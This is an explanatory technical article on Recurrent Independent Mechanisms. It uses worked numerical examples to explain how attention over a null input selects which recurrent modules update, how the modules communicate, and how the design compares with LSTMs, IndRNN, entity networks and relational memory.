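# Recurrent Independent Mechanisms: context-dependent module activation and the evidence for compositional generalisation

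## Sequence models, modules and the assumption of independent mechanisms

Recurrent Independent Mechanisms (RIMs) are a neural network design for sequential data, such as video frames or characters in a text. An ordinary recurrent network keeps one memory and rewrites all of it at every step. A RIM network divides its memory among several modules, each a small recurrent network with its own weights. Only a few modules change at each step, and which ones depends on the current input and the modules' own contents.

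Goyal, Lamb and colleagues introduced the design in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*. They posted the paper in September 2019, and it appeared as a spotlight at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in May 2021. They claimed that the modules specialise, each taking on part of the process that generates the data, and that this allows "dramatically improved generalization" on tasks where some factors differ systematically between training and evaluation.

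The claim has two steps, and either can fail on its own. Modules can switch on and off without dividing up the work sensibly, and even a sensible division might not help when conditions change. Judging either step takes some background in sequence models and in causal inference, where the phrase "independent mechanisms" comes from.

### Recurrent networks and the LSTM

A recurrent network reads a sequence one element at a time. Between elements it carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, which is its only record of the past. In the plainest version the update is

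h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b)

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the state after reading it, and W, U and b are learned weights that stay the same at every step. The function tanh maps each number into the range from −1 to 1. The state has n numbers, called units, and W has n × n entries. The entry in row i and column j sets how strongly unit j's old value affects unit i's new one, so every unit can affect every other unit at every step.

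Training such a network on long sequences is hard. Take a single unit with no tanh and a recurrent weight of 0.9. Fifty steps after an input of 1, only about 0.005 of it remains. The error signal that training sends back through the same fifty steps shrinks by the same factor, so the network barely learns from it. With a weight of 1.1 the input grows to about 117 instead. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, dealt with this by adding a protected memory cell, with learned gates that open and close access to it. Their network, the LSTM, is the main point of comparison for RIMs. In its modern form the core of it is

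c_t = f_t ⊙ c_{t−1} + i_t ⊙ c̃_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The cell is c_t, and c̃_t is a candidate for new content. The forget gate f_t, the input gate i_t and the output gate o_t are lists of numbers between 0 and 1. With the forget gate at 1 and the input gate at 0, the cell keeps its content exactly, for as long as the gates stay that way. (The forget gate is an addition from 2000.) Hochreiter and Schmidhuber reported that the LSTM could bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps, even with noisy input.

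An LSTM's gates protect its memory but don't divide it into separate modules. Each gate depends on the whole input and the whole previous state, so an LSTM with 600 units is still one monolithic model.

### Key-value attention

The other ingredient is attention, a way of reading from a set of items by content instead of by position. Suppose the items are the rows of a matrix, say one row per patch of an image. Each row yields a key, which serves for matching, and a value, which is the content to read out. Whatever is doing the reading supplies a query. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the formula in Goyal and colleagues, which follows the transformer architecture, is

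Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The product QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, which measures how well they match. Dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores from growing with d. The softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so the weights in each row are positive and add up to 1.

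Suppose a query is (2, 0, 0, 0) and the input has two rows, with keys (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0), so d is 4 and √d is 2. The dot products are 4 and 0, and the scaled scores are 2 and 0. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the weights are 7.39/8.39 and 1/8.39, or roughly 0.88 and 0.12. If the values are (10, 0) and (0, 10), the result is (8.8, 1.2), which is mostly row one's value with a little of row two's. If the query were four times longer, the weight on row one would exceed 0.999, and attention would nearly copy that row's value.

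The weights on the two rows sum to 1, so a better match for one row reduces the weight on the other. The formula doesn't tie a query to a position, so the same learned parameters work on any number of rows, in any order. Goyal and colleagues compare this to a function in a programming language, which accepts any variable of the right type as its argument. In a RIM network, the queries come from the modules' states. The modules use attention to read the input and to read one another, and the scores from reading the input also determine which modules become active.

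### Independence of mechanisms

Causal inference studies which things bring about others, as opposed to which merely occur together. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard example of the altitude A and average annual temperature T of weather stations. Their joint distribution can be written as P(A)P(T|A) or P(T)P(A|T). Both are mathematically correct, but only P(A)P(T|A) follows the physics, because altitude affects temperature and not the reverse. Stations in Austria and Switzerland stand at different altitudes, so P(A) differs between the two countries. Altitude affects temperature in nearly the same way in both, so P(T|A) carries over from one to the other. Neither P(T) nor P(A|T) carries over like this.

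For a system with many variables, the causal version of the factorisation is

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁ | pa₁) × … × p(xₙ | paₙ)

where paᵢ stands for the direct causes of variable xᵢ, and each factor is a mechanism. The independent mechanisms assumption is that these factors are "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". Not influencing means that someone can change one mechanism and leave the rest as they were. Not informing means that knowledge of one mechanism reveals nothing about the others. Schölkopf and colleagues make this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Two mechanisms, written out as strings, are independent if compressing them together saves no space over compressing them one by one. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so this is a definition and not a practical test.

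The independence assumption applies to mechanisms, and most variables in a causal system will depend on each other even if all of its mechanisms are independent. Altitude and temperature, for example, are strongly correlated, but the mechanism linking them does not depend on where people built weather stations.

Goyal and colleagues make the same point with two moving balls. While the balls are apart, the next position and velocity of each depend on its own position, its own velocity and the Earth's gravity, because the pull of the other ball is too weak to matter. When they collide, each ball's velocity briefly depends on the other's, and then each moves on its own again. Their paths are now correlated, so seeing where one ball went gives some information about the other, but the rules of motion have not changed. A model suited to this world would follow each ball separately and exchange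 information between them only at collisions.

However, the example fits one half of the assumption better than the other. Neither ball's law of motion influences the other's, but both balls follow the same law, so you can infer a lot about how one moves from how the other does. In the compression sense, the two mechanisms are almost completely dependent. A network that learned separate weights for each ball would have to learn the same physics twice. Some systems violate the assumption outright, such as those whose parts have evolved or been engineered to fit each other.

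The assumption matters to machine learning because it bears on how models adapt when data change. Most theory and most benchmarks suppose that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. In an out-of-distribution test, the test data differ systematically from the training data, for example by having longer sequences or more objects. Compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, is a narrower demand. Schölkopf and colleagues' sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms. If so, a model whose parts match the mechanisms should need to adjust only a few parts, while a model that mixes the mechanisms together may need to adjust all of its parts.

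In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) considered the case of one cause and one effect. They argued that if only the distribution of the cause shifts, there is no reason to expect the mechanism to change, so the distribution of the effect given the cause stays the same. But they warned that a learned predictor may still need adapting. With finite data, training tends to favour a simple function that fits well where examples were plentiful, and that function may be wrong where the new examples lie. Matching modules to mechanisms would therefore remove one source of failure, but a network could still fail on new inputs for this reason.

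### The cost of a shared state

Goyal and colleagues object to leaving an ordinary recurrent network to discover the separation by itself, because most machine learning models have a built-in bias towards the assumption "that all processes interact". If k unrelated processes share one recurrent state, training would have to undo this bias by setting a fraction (k−1)/k of the recurrent connections to exactly zero to keep the processes apart.

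If k processes share the n units equally, each has n/k units. The matrix W has n² entries. Each process has (n/k)² entries connecting its own units, which makes n²/k across all k processes. The remaining n² − n²/k entries connect different processes and must be zero, so the fraction of entries that must be zero is (k−1)/k.

With two processes, half of the connections must be zero, and with ten, nine tenths must be. In a plain recurrent network with 600 units, W has 360,000 entries, so two processes require 180,000 exact zeros and ten require 324,000. An LSTM has four such matrices, one for each gate and one for the candidate content, so it needs four times as many zeros.

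Ordinary training adjusts weights in small steps, and nothing in particular makes them stop at exactly zero. A weight near zero is often still a problem because its effect accumulates over time. If a unit should hold its value but has a stray weight of 0.001 from a unit of another process that stays at 1, the stored value is off by 0.2 after 200 steps. In the conference talk slides for *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms*, Goyal (2021) accordingly lists easier long-term storage, free of interference, among the reasons for separate dynamics.

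The count shows that separation is awkward for a monolithic model to learn, not that it is impossible. It assumes that each unit serves only one process. A purely linear network could keep two processes separate in mixed coordinates with almost no weights at zero, although applying tanh to each unit mostly prevents this. An LSTM can also close its gates to block a leak. For many tasks, a rough separation may be enough. Only experiments can show how much the zeros matter in practice.

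Removing the cross-connections also has a drawback. Two balls that collide cannot affect each other in the model, so the designer has to restore some channel between the modules.

### Competing experts

An earlier experiment had already produced specialised modules from unlabelled data, in a simpler setting without sequences. In *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms*, Parascandolo, Kilbertus and colleagues (2017) altered half of the training images in MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, and left the other half clean. Each altered image underwent one of ten transformations: a shift of four pixels in one of eight directions, an inversion of contrast, or added noise. The task was to learn to undo all ten transformations without labels showing which image had undergone which, and without a clean copy of any altered image.

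They used ten small networks, called experts, and a further network, called the discriminator, which learned to tell clean digits from the experts' output. Training went like this:

1. Every expert receives the same altered image and produces its own attempt at a clean digit.
2. The discriminator scores each attempt for how much it resembles a clean digit.
3. The expert with the highest score wins the image, and only its weights change, so as to score higher still.

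An expert that is slightly better at removing noise therefore wins more of the noisy images, is trained on more of them, and improves further. The experts specialise because the tasks are unrelated, so getting better at removing noise does not help an expert shift a digit to the left.

In 7 of 10 runs, each expert inverted exactly one transformation. In the other three, one expert inverted two and another inverted none. A standard digit classifier labelled about 40% of the transformed images correctly, and after the experts had processed them, its accuracy came close to the 99% it achieved on clean images. The experts also worked on Omniglot, a set of handwritten letters not used in their training. Single networks trained in the same way never learned more than one of the ten inversions, even with about twice as many weights as all ten experts combined.

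The result depended on how the experts were initialised and how many there were. Before the competition started, Parascandolo and colleagues trained every expert to copy its input, so that all began roughly level. When they started from random weights instead, only one run in ten went reasonably well. One expert would win images from many tasks early on, and the rest couldn't catch up. Training five times longer did not help. With sixteen experts for ten transformations, six went unused, but with only six experts the classifier's accuracy never passed 72%.

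Parascandolo and colleagues also applied three transformations to each Omniglot letter and recovered the originals by using the three matching experts one after another, although no training image had undergone more than one transformation. This is a case of recombining learned parts, but the researchers knew which transformations they had used and picked the experts themselves, so the system did not have to work out which experts the new combination needed.

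Their paper ends by proposing recurrent networks to handle several mechanisms that act on the data at the same time. RIMs take up much the same idea, and Schölkopf is an author of both papers. Goyal and colleagues cite the earlier paper for the view that competition tends to produce independent modules, and they attach the same condition, that independent mechanisms must have generated the data.

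RIM networks do not keep the discriminator from the expert work. *Learning Causal Mechanisms through Orthogonal Neural Networks* (2023), a follow-up to that work, identifies the discriminator as the part the whole method depends on, since it can't assign images to experts if it can't distinguish their outputs. In Parascandolo's system, the discriminator scores the experts' outputs, and the expert with the best output wins the image. In a RIM network, a module wins a time step by giving the input a high attention score before processing it. Only the error on the overall task, passed back through the network during training, corrects a bad choice.

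## How context selects the active modules

At each time step, a RIM network activates exactly k_A of its k_T modules. The designer fixes both numbers before training. Which modules activate depends on the context, meaning the current input and the state each module has carried over from earlier steps.

### From input to ranking

The input at step t is a matrix x_t with one row per element. A character in a text gives a single row. An image gives one row for each position in the output of a convolutional network, which turns patches of the image into lists of features. Selection then runs in five steps:

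1. Add a row of zeros, the null input, to x_t. Call the result X.
2. Multiply X by a weight matrix W^k to get one key per row, and by W^v to get one value per row.
3. Multiply each module's state h_k by that module's own weight matrix W_k^q to get its query.
4. For each module, match its query against every key with the attention formula, applying the softmax over the rows. The module now has one weight for the null input and one for each real row.
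5. Rank the modules by their weight on the null input, lowest first, and activate the first k_A.

In symbols, module k reads

A_k = softmax(h_k W_k^q (X W^k)ᵀ / √d) X W^v

and if the module is active, it updates its state using A_k.

The null input gives every module a fixed reference score of 0, because the matrix W^k maps a row of zeros to a key of zeros, whose dot product with any query is 0. If the input has one real row and a module gives it the score s, the module's weight on the input is e^s/(e^s + 1), which is above one half only when s is positive. Without the zero row, the softmax over a single element would give every module a weight of 1 whatever its state, so the modules could not be ranked.

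The null row's value is also zero, so attention to it adds nothing to what the module reads. A module with a weight of 0.88 on the input reads the input's value at 88% strength, and one with a weight of 0.27 reads it at 27%. The weight therefore determines both the module's rank and how strongly it reads the input.

Goyal and colleagues call this top-down attention because the queries come from the modules' states, not from the input. They took the idea from Robert Desimone and John Duncan's biased competition theory, in which the brain's systems compete for limited processing capacity and signals from higher areas favour some of them. In a RIM network, the capacity limit is the number k_A.

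### Four modules and two possible inputs

Suppose there are four modules with k_A = 2, one input element, and keys with four entries, so √d = 2. Input A has the key (2, 0, 0, 0) and input B has the key (0, 2, 0, 0), so a module's score for A is the first entry of its query and its score for B is the second. The four queries begin (2.0, −1.0), (0.5, 1.5), (−1.0, 2.5) and (1.0, 0.0), and their other entries are zero.

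| Module | Score for A | Weight on A | Score for B | Weight on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.88 | −1.0 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| 3 | −1.0 | 0.27 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.0 | 0.50 |

When the modules hold the same states, input A activates modules 1 and 4, while input B activates modules 2 and 3.

A change in the modules' states can also change which modules are selected. Suppose A arrives twice in a row. At the first arrival, modules 1 and 4 update, while modules 2 and 3 keep their old states. At the second arrival, modules 2 and 3 therefore have the same queries and the same weights, 0.62 and 0.27, but modules 1 and 4 have new queries. If the first entry of module 1's query has dropped from 2.0 to 0.2, its weight on A is now 0.55, and module 2 takes its place. Because an inactive module's weight on a repeated input stays the same, the selection can change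 only if the weights of the previously active modules change.

### Competition through the ranking alone

The four weights on A add up to 2.5 rather than 1 because the softmax normalises over the rows that one module can read, not over the modules. A higher score for one module therefore does not lower another's weight. The modules compete only in the ranking. If a fifth module with a score of 1.5 joined the network, its weight would be 0.82 and module 4 would become inactive, though module 4's weight would still be 0.73.

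Because the modules are ranked, it also follows that no particular weight guarantees activation. Module 2 puts more than half of its attention on A and remains inactive. If all four modules had given A a score of about −3, with weights near 0.05, the top two would still have updated. A module can score the input as irrelevant, but the network can't leave all of its modules inactive, even when the input is blank. The chosen modules then run their usual update on an almost empty reading.

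The scores may also not be strictly comparable across modules. Each module computes its query with its own matrix, and the formula doesn't keep the queries to a common length. If module 2's query were five times longer and pointed the same way, its score for A would rise from 0.5 to 2.5, and it would rank above module 1. A module can therefore be selected because its query matches the input well or because its query is long. Only training on the task can correct for this.

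### Several rows and several heads

With more than one real row, the weight on the null input is 1/(1 + e^{s₁} + … + e^{s_n}), where s₁ to s_n are the module's scores for the n rows. For example, in an image with 64 positions, one module might score 3.0 at a single position and 0 at the other 63, while a second module scores 0.3 at every position. Their weights on the null input are 0.0119 and 0.0114, so the module with a weak match at every position ranks ahead of the module with one clear match.

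Goyal and colleagues also describe the rule as choosing the modules with the highest softmax value for the real input. With one real row, this is the same as choosing the modules that put the least attention on the null input. With many rows, the two rules are the same only if the value means the total over all the real rows. If it meant the largest weight on any single row, the order in the example would reverse, because the module with the clear match puts a weight of 0.24 on one row, while the other module puts no more than 0.016 on any real row. The null-input rule is their more explicit statement, which favours reading the value as the total.

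The network can also use several attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values, so a module with four heads can attend to four kinds of information at once. Goyal and colleagues rank the modules by their attention to the input, averaged over the heads, so a module with a moderate match on all heads can rank above one with an excellent match on a single head. For example, input weights of 0.98, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 average 0.32, while four weights of 0.50 average 0.50. The default was four heads for the input, but they used one head in two of the main tests, the copying task and classifying digits read pixel by pixel.

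### Bias terms and the rule in practice

The claim that the null score is 0 depends on the input attention formula having no bias, the learned constant that many neural network layers add after multiplying by the weights. If the key map had a bias b, the null key would be b instead of zero, and module k would give it the score β = h_k W_k^q · b/√d. The map would also add b to every real key, so every real score would shift by β too. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so the attention weights would not change. A bias in the value map would change the modules' input, because the null row would then pass them a constant vector.

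A bias in the keys can change which modules run if the null input has its own key network. *Learning to Combine Top-Down and Bottom-Up Signals in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Mittal, Lamb and colleagues, 2020) extends RIMs to several layers, and its pseudocode gives the null vector a separate network. The pseudocode describes all such networks as fully connected but does not specify whether they have biases. With a bias, the null score would be learned rather than fixed, and it would differ between modules and change as the states changed. In the example, if module 1's null score were 1.8 and the others' stayed at 0, module 1's weight on A would drop from 0.88 to 0.55. Module 2 would then replace it, although module 1 still matches A best.

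The selection rule is clearest in the same pseudocode, which sorts the column of null weights and activates the modules with the lowest ones. Goyal and colleagues give the same rule in their main text, but their implementation notes are less clear. In the notes, they compute the top-k attention weights on the null input and then apply a mask. Read literally, that would activate the modules that ignore the input most, so the mask presumably switches these modules off. They also describe the zero row in the notes as something they tried in addition, but treat it as part of the standard method in the main text. A smaller inconsistency is that the formula has a single W^k and a single W^v for all modules, whereas the text and notes describe separate attention weights for each module. The null score is 0 either way, but with separate key maps the modules no longer compute their scores from the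 same key.

In the layered version, each module's softmax covers the null input, the layer below and the layer above. A module with little attention on the null input may therefore be reading mostly from the layer above. An active module in the layered network is one that ranked high for its combined attention to the two layers, whereas in a one-layer RIM network it ranked high for attention to the input.

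### Competition at each position, and slot attention

Goyal and colleagues also describe a variant for images, in which modules compete separately for each position and the k_A modules with the highest attention on a position win it. The aim is for different modules to specialise in different regions. They describe this competition in the text, but their formula for the variant omits it and uses the same softmax within each module, without the null row.

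Since each module's weights over the positions must now sum to 1, a module that spreads its attention is at a disadvantage. For example, with two modules, two positions and k_A = 1, suppose module 1 gives both positions a score of 2.0, while module 2 gives the left position 0 and the right position 1.0. After the softmax, the left and right weights are 0.50 and 0.50 for module 1, and 0.27 and 0.73 for module 2. Module 1 wins the left position, and module 2 wins the right one despite its lower score there. Both modules are active, so in this variant k_A no longer limits the number of active modules in the whole network.

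In slot attention, a 2020 method for finding objects in images, the competition happens in the softmax itself. The slots are state vectors, each meant to track one object. For each position in the image, the softmax runs over the slots, so their weights on that position sum to 1. If the two modules above were slots, the one with the higher scores would get a weight of 0.88 on the left position and 0.73 on the right one. Each slot then takes a weighted average of the positions and updates its state, and the process repeats a few times. Imbue's *A PyTorch implementation of slot attention* (2021) includes pictures from a trained model that divides objects, or parts of objects, among its slots.

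In the four-module example, a softmax over the modules would give them weights on input A of 0.61, 0.14, 0.03 and 0.22, which sum to 1. If module 2's score rose from 0.5 to 2.0, module 1's weight would drop to 0.41, whereas in a RIM network it would stay at 0.88. Slots therefore compete for shares of each input, and every slot updates. RIM modules can all put a high weight on the same element, but only the top-ranked modules update.

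### Gradients through a hard choice

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which measures how the task error would respond to a small change in that weight. The choice of the top k_A modules can be written as a mask, with a 1 for each active module and a 0 for each inactive one. A small change in a module's score usually leaves the mask unchanged, except when two modules tie at the cut-off, where the mask jumps. The gradient through the mask is therefore zero almost everywhere, and training gets no direct signal about whether a different set of modules would have done better.

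Modules still learn their queries through what they read. With a single input element, an active module reads w·v, where w is its weight on the input and v is the input's value. This reading changes with the score at the rate w(1 − w)·v. For input A, the factor w(1 − w) is 0.10 for module 1 and 0.20 for module 4. If reading A more strongly would reduce the error, training raises module 4's score for A, so the module also ranks higher the next time a similar input arrives. If a weaker reading would reduce the error, training lowers its score and rank.

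For module 2, the factor would be 0.24, the largest among the three modules with a positive score. But module 2 is inactive, so the mask discards its reading, and the query weights that produced it get no gradient from this step. Training can therefore lower the score of an active module that handled an input badly, but it can't directly raise the score of an inactive module that would have handled it well. An inactive module becomes active only if the scores of the others drop, or if its own score rises because of changes elsewhere, for example in the keys or in its weights after steps where it was active.

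Several methods approximate the gradient of a hard choice, for example by using the hard choice to compute the output but treating it as soft when sending the error back. Goyal and colleagues describe no method of this kind. *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (Madan, Ke and colleagues, 2021) calls the selection differentiable and attributes this to a sparse softmax, which sets some weights to exactly zero and divides the total among the others. But a module whose weight is exactly zero gets no gradient through that weight, so the sparse softmax does not help the inactive modules.

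An August 2020 blog post about RIMs raises the concern that a few modules could come to dominate. Modules that happen to win early get more training, so they win more often, and the others may go largely unused. Parascandolo and colleagues had seen this among their experts when the experts started from random weights. Goyal and colleagues include no term in training to spread the work evenly across modules. The blog post overstates the problem in one respect, because an inactive module does not stop learning entirely. Its state stays unchanged while it is inactive, so error signals from later steps can still reach the step at which it was last active. Other modules can also read its state, which sends back a training signal too.

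The formulas also partly guard against a module never becoming active, though neither the paper nor the blog post discusses this. Recurrent networks usually start each sequence with all states at zero. Because the query map has no bias, a module with a zero state has a zero query and gives every input a score of 0. Until the module has been active in the current sequence, its weight on a single-element input stays at 0.50. It will become active at any step where fewer than k_A of the other modules have a score of 0 or more, so the safeguard works only if the other modules sometimes give negative scores. At the first step of each sequence, all modules tie, and the order in which the software sorts equal numbers determines which ones run. Learned starting states, or a bias in the query map, would break the tie.

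### Gates, dormant units and soft attention

An LSTM also uses context to decide what to update, but its gates work unit by unit. In a RIM network, one yes-or-no decision covers all the units of a module, and the module's score depends on its own state and the input. A RIM network always updates k_A modules, while an LSTM can open any number of gates at once. For the copying task, Goyal and colleagues divided 600 units into six modules of 100. With k_A = 4, two modules, or 200 units, stay exactly as they were at each step. An LSTM's gates can come close to this, but small changes accumulate over time. The two methods can be combined, because a module can itself be a small LSTM.

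Several earlier networks keep part of their state dormant, but most of the well-known ones choose that part without using the content of the input. The Clockwork RNN (2014) divides its units into groups that update at fixed periods. With periods of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the first three groups update at step 12 and the last does not, whatever the input is. Zoneout (2016) randomly chooses units to keep their previous values during training, which discourages the network from relying too much on any one of them. In the Phased LSTM (2016), each unit can update only during a short window in each cycle of a learned rhythm, and the timing of that window does not depend on the input.

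Earlier recurrent networks also used content to decide when to update. The hierarchical multiscale recurrent network (2016), which Goyal and colleagues list among such designs, learns from the data when a layer should update its state, copy it or clear it. The recurrent entity network, also from 2016, has an independent gate for each memory slot, so any number of slots can change at once. Goyal and colleagues point to two differences between RIMs and the dormant-unit designs. RIMs split the recurrent dynamics into modules with their own weights, and they use attention to control what each module reads, while many of the earlier methods controlled only whether a part of the network ran.

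In ordinary soft attention, such as a transformer's, every reader takes a weighted mixture of the items and updates. A RIM network also uses the attention scores to choose which readers update. Routers in mixture-of-experts models make a hard top-k choice too, but they score the experts with a separate learned function of the token, whereas a RIM module's score depends on its own current hidden state.

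In the implementation that Goyal and colleagues describe, selecting modules restricts which states may change but does not save computing time. The program computes the update for every module and then uses the mask to discard the updates of the inactive ones.

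## How modules update, keep their state and exchange information

After the ranking in each time step, each active module updates its state from what it read of the input and then reads from the states of all the modules, while inactive modules do neither.

### Updating or keeping the state

Write h_k for the state of module k at the start of the step and A_k for what it read from the input. The first stage is

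h̃_k = D_k(h_k, A_k) if module k is active

h̃_k = h_k if module k is inactive

D_k is an ordinary LSTM or a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler variant with two gates and no separate memory cell. Each module has its own weights for D_k and reuses them at every step. The formula includes no other module's state, so modules exchange no information at this stage.

The modules may still receive very similar inputs. In *Modular Neural Networks for Video Prediction*, a master's thesis that retested RIMs, Lin (2022) points out that if the input is a single vector, each A_k is the same vector multiplied by a different number. This holds when the modules share one value map and use one attention head.

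An inactive module copies its state exactly from one step to the next, so error signals pass back through the state at full strength, however long the module stays inactive. Goyal and colleagues therefore write that the gradient still flows through an inactive module. Lin writes that inactivity blocks the gradient, which is true of the weights of D_k, because they get no correction from steps when the module is inactive.

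Copying an inactive module's state exactly is good for storing facts, but less suitable for tracking a process that continues out of sight. If a ball rolls behind a wall, an inactive module tracking it keeps the ball's last recorded position. The network must either keep selecting that module while the ball is hidden or work out the new position elsewhere. The 2021 talk slides by Goyal and colleagues describe inactive modules as following "the default dynamics", which could allow the tracked position to keep updating. In the paper, however, the default dynamics are the active modules' own updates, and the states of inactive modules do not change.

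### Communication attention

In the second stage, every module j computes a key κ_j and a value v_j from its state h̃_j, and every active module k also computes a query q_k. Each module has its own weight matrices for this. An active module then ends the step with the state

h′_k = h̃_k + Σ_j w_kj v_j

where Σ_j adds over all k_T modules, and the weights w_kj are the softmax over j of the scores q_k·κ_j/√d. An inactive module ends the step with the state it started with. Because the active modules update before they exchange anything, one of them can read at step t what another has just taken from the input at step t.

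Suppose again that modules 1 and 4 of four are active, and that module 1's scaled scores for the four keys are 0, 0, 2 and 0. Its weights are then 0.10, 0.10, 0.71 and 0.10. Suppose also that module 1's state after its own update is (1.0, 0.5), that module 3's value is (0, 2) and that the other values are zero. Module 1 then reads (0, 1.42), and adding this to its state gives (1.0, 1.92). Module 3's state does not change, because module 3 is inactive, but module 1 can still read from it.

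Goyal and colleagues keep inactive modules readable because a module that is irrelevant to the current input may still hold context that an active module needs. For example, one module may have stored the colour of a locked door that an agent passed a hundred steps ago. When the agent finds a key, the module that handles the key can look up the colour. An inactive module can't receive anything, so if module 1 stores something that module 3 needs while module 3 is inactive, module 3 can get it only when it is next active, and only if module 1 still holds it.

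The term h̃_k on the right-hand side is a residual connection, so the module adds what it reads to its state instead of replacing the state. Goyal and colleagues include this connection to keep gradients from vanishing or exploding over long sequences by giving them a direct path around the attention step.

Communication attention has no null input, so an active module's weights on the modules always add up to 1. But it can put most of its weight on itself, since it is one of the modules it reads from. Goyal and colleagues note that, because of this self-attention, even a network with a single module is not quite an LSTM.

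Goyal and colleagues describe the modules as communicating sparingly, but active modules communicate at every step. With six modules and four active, 24 of the 36 pairs of reader and source are in use, and the softmax gives each of these pairs some weight. Goyal and colleagues also mention, as an option, a stricter version in which each module reads only from its top-scoring sources. *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication* (2021) instead made the result of the communication attention discrete, which limits the set of messages a module can receive. With this change, RIMs did better at adding numbers when the gap after the numbers differed in length from training, and moderately better at classifying digits at unfamiliar resolutions.

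### Meanings of "independent"

The modules are independent in three senses:

- **Separate parameters.** Most weights belong to a single module, so changing one module's weights leaves the functions that the others compute as they were. There are exceptions, such as the key and value maps for the input in Goyal and colleagues' formula. Lin adds that implementations usually give all modules the same query matrix too.
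- **Separate default dynamics.** Before communication, a module's next state depends only on its own state and the input.
- **Limited communication.** Modules affect one another's states only through attention, and only active modules read.

The modules' states can still be statistically dependent. If the input is either +1 or −1 and two active modules both store it, their states match every time, although the modules have separate weights and have exchanged nothing. Variables in a causal system, such as altitude and temperature, can also be dependent. Goyal and colleagues contrast their view with much of the research on disentangling factors of variation, which assumes that the high-level variables are independent of each other.

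The three properties also do not guarantee that the modules match independent mechanisms in the data. Two modules with separate weights can learn the same function. The slides list diversity among modules as a goal, but Goyal and colleagues describe no training term that rewards it. Modules that update separately may also learn to rely on each other's messages. When Lin switched off communication in a trained network, the network's predictions became much worse, even though the objects in the videos moved independently.

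### IndRNN, entity networks and the Relational Memory Core

Three earlier recurrent designs also divide the state into parts, but none has all three kinds of independence.

Li, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)*, took the division down to single units. Unit n follows

h_n,t = σ(w_n x_t + u_n h_n,t−1 + b_n)

where σ is a simple nonlinear function. The unit's own previous value is the only past state it sees, and the single number u_n replaces a whole row of the recurrent matrix. A layer of 600 units therefore has 600 recurrent weights, where a plain recurrent network has 360,000. The error signal through time depends on powers of u_n, so it is easy to control. For sequences of 1,000 steps, Li and colleagues kept u_n below the thousandth root of 2, about 1.0007, so the signal can at most double.

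All IndRNN units update at every step, and information from different units combines only in the next layer. Stacking layers can undo much of this separation, since Li and colleagues showed that two layers of linear units can reproduce any linear recurrent network whose recurrent matrix can be diagonalised. Cutting the connections within a layer therefore doesn't force units to follow separate processes. Goyal and colleagues draw on IndRNN to suggest that RIMs may do well on long sequences partly because smaller recurrent matrices ease vanishing and exploding gradients. That benefit would not require any specialisation.

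In the recurrent entity network of Henaff, Weston and colleagues (2016), in *Tracking the World State with Recurrent Entity Networks*, each memory slot j has a content h_j and a learned key w_j. When the network reads a sentence, encoded as a vector s, it computes a gate between 0 and 1 for each slot:

g_j = σ(s·h_j + s·w_j)

The gate g_j opens if the sentence matches the slot's key or its content. The slot then adds g_j times a candidate update to its content and rescales the result to length 1, which weakens its earlier content. All slots compute their candidates with the same weight matrices, and no slot reads another's content.

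Henaff and colleagues illustrate this with two sentences, "Mary picked up the ball" and "Mary went to the garden". The second sentence changes the ball's location without mentioning the ball. After the first sentence, the ball's slot records that Mary has the ball, so its content matches the second sentence and its gate can open. In a RIM network, the ball's module wouldn't need its own record of Mary's movements. It could read her location from another module, but only at steps when it was active.

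The Relational Memory Core of Santoro, Faulkner and colleagues (2018), in *Relational recurrent neural networks*, does the opposite and lets everything interact. With the memory slots as the rows of a matrix M, and [M; x] standing for the same matrix with the input as an extra row, the proposed new memory is

M̃ = softmax(M W^q ([M; x] W^k)ᵀ/√d) [M; x] W^v

One attention operation lets every slot read the input and all the slots at every step. Gates like those of an LSTM then determine how much of the proposed update each slot adopts.

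Santoro and colleagues wanted this interaction for tasks that depend on relations between stored items. In one test, the network was given a series of vectors and had to identify, for example, the one sixth farthest from a given vector. The Relational Memory Core reached 91% accuracy, while an LSTM and another memory network never passed 30%. Limiting communication may therefore reduce accuracy on such tasks. However, Santoro and colleagues warned that even one round of attention can spread information across the memory, making it hard to tell what each slot holds. The same caution applies to the active modules of a RIM network, which take in a mixture of information from all the others.

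| Design | Weights | What updates at each step | Exchange between parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIM network | Mostly separate for each module | Only the k_A active modules | Active modules read from all modules |
| IndRNN | Separate for each unit | Every unit | None within a layer |
| Recurrent entity network | One set for all slots | Every slot, in proportion to its gate | None |
| Relational Memory Core | One set for all slots | Every slot, subject to gates | Every slot reads from all slots |

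Goyal and colleagues say in their comparison that the Relational Memory Core has "modular computation flow" and IndRNN does not. This looks reversed, because they define the property as each part having its own default dynamics, and elsewhere they describe IndRNN's units as completely independent and the Relational Memory Core's parts as all interacting.

### Counting the weights

An LSTM has four recurrent matrices, so one with 600 units has 4 × 600² = 1,440,000 recurrent weights. Six LSTM modules of 100 units each have 6 × 4 × 100² = 240,000, one sixth as many. The other 1,200,000 weights are connections between modules, which a monolithic model would have to learn to set to zero. Li and colleagues report 67,000 parameters for an LSTM with 128 units and two inputs, which is consistent with four recurrent matrices. These have 4 × 128² = 65,536 weights, and adding 1,024 input weights and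 512 biases gives 67,072.

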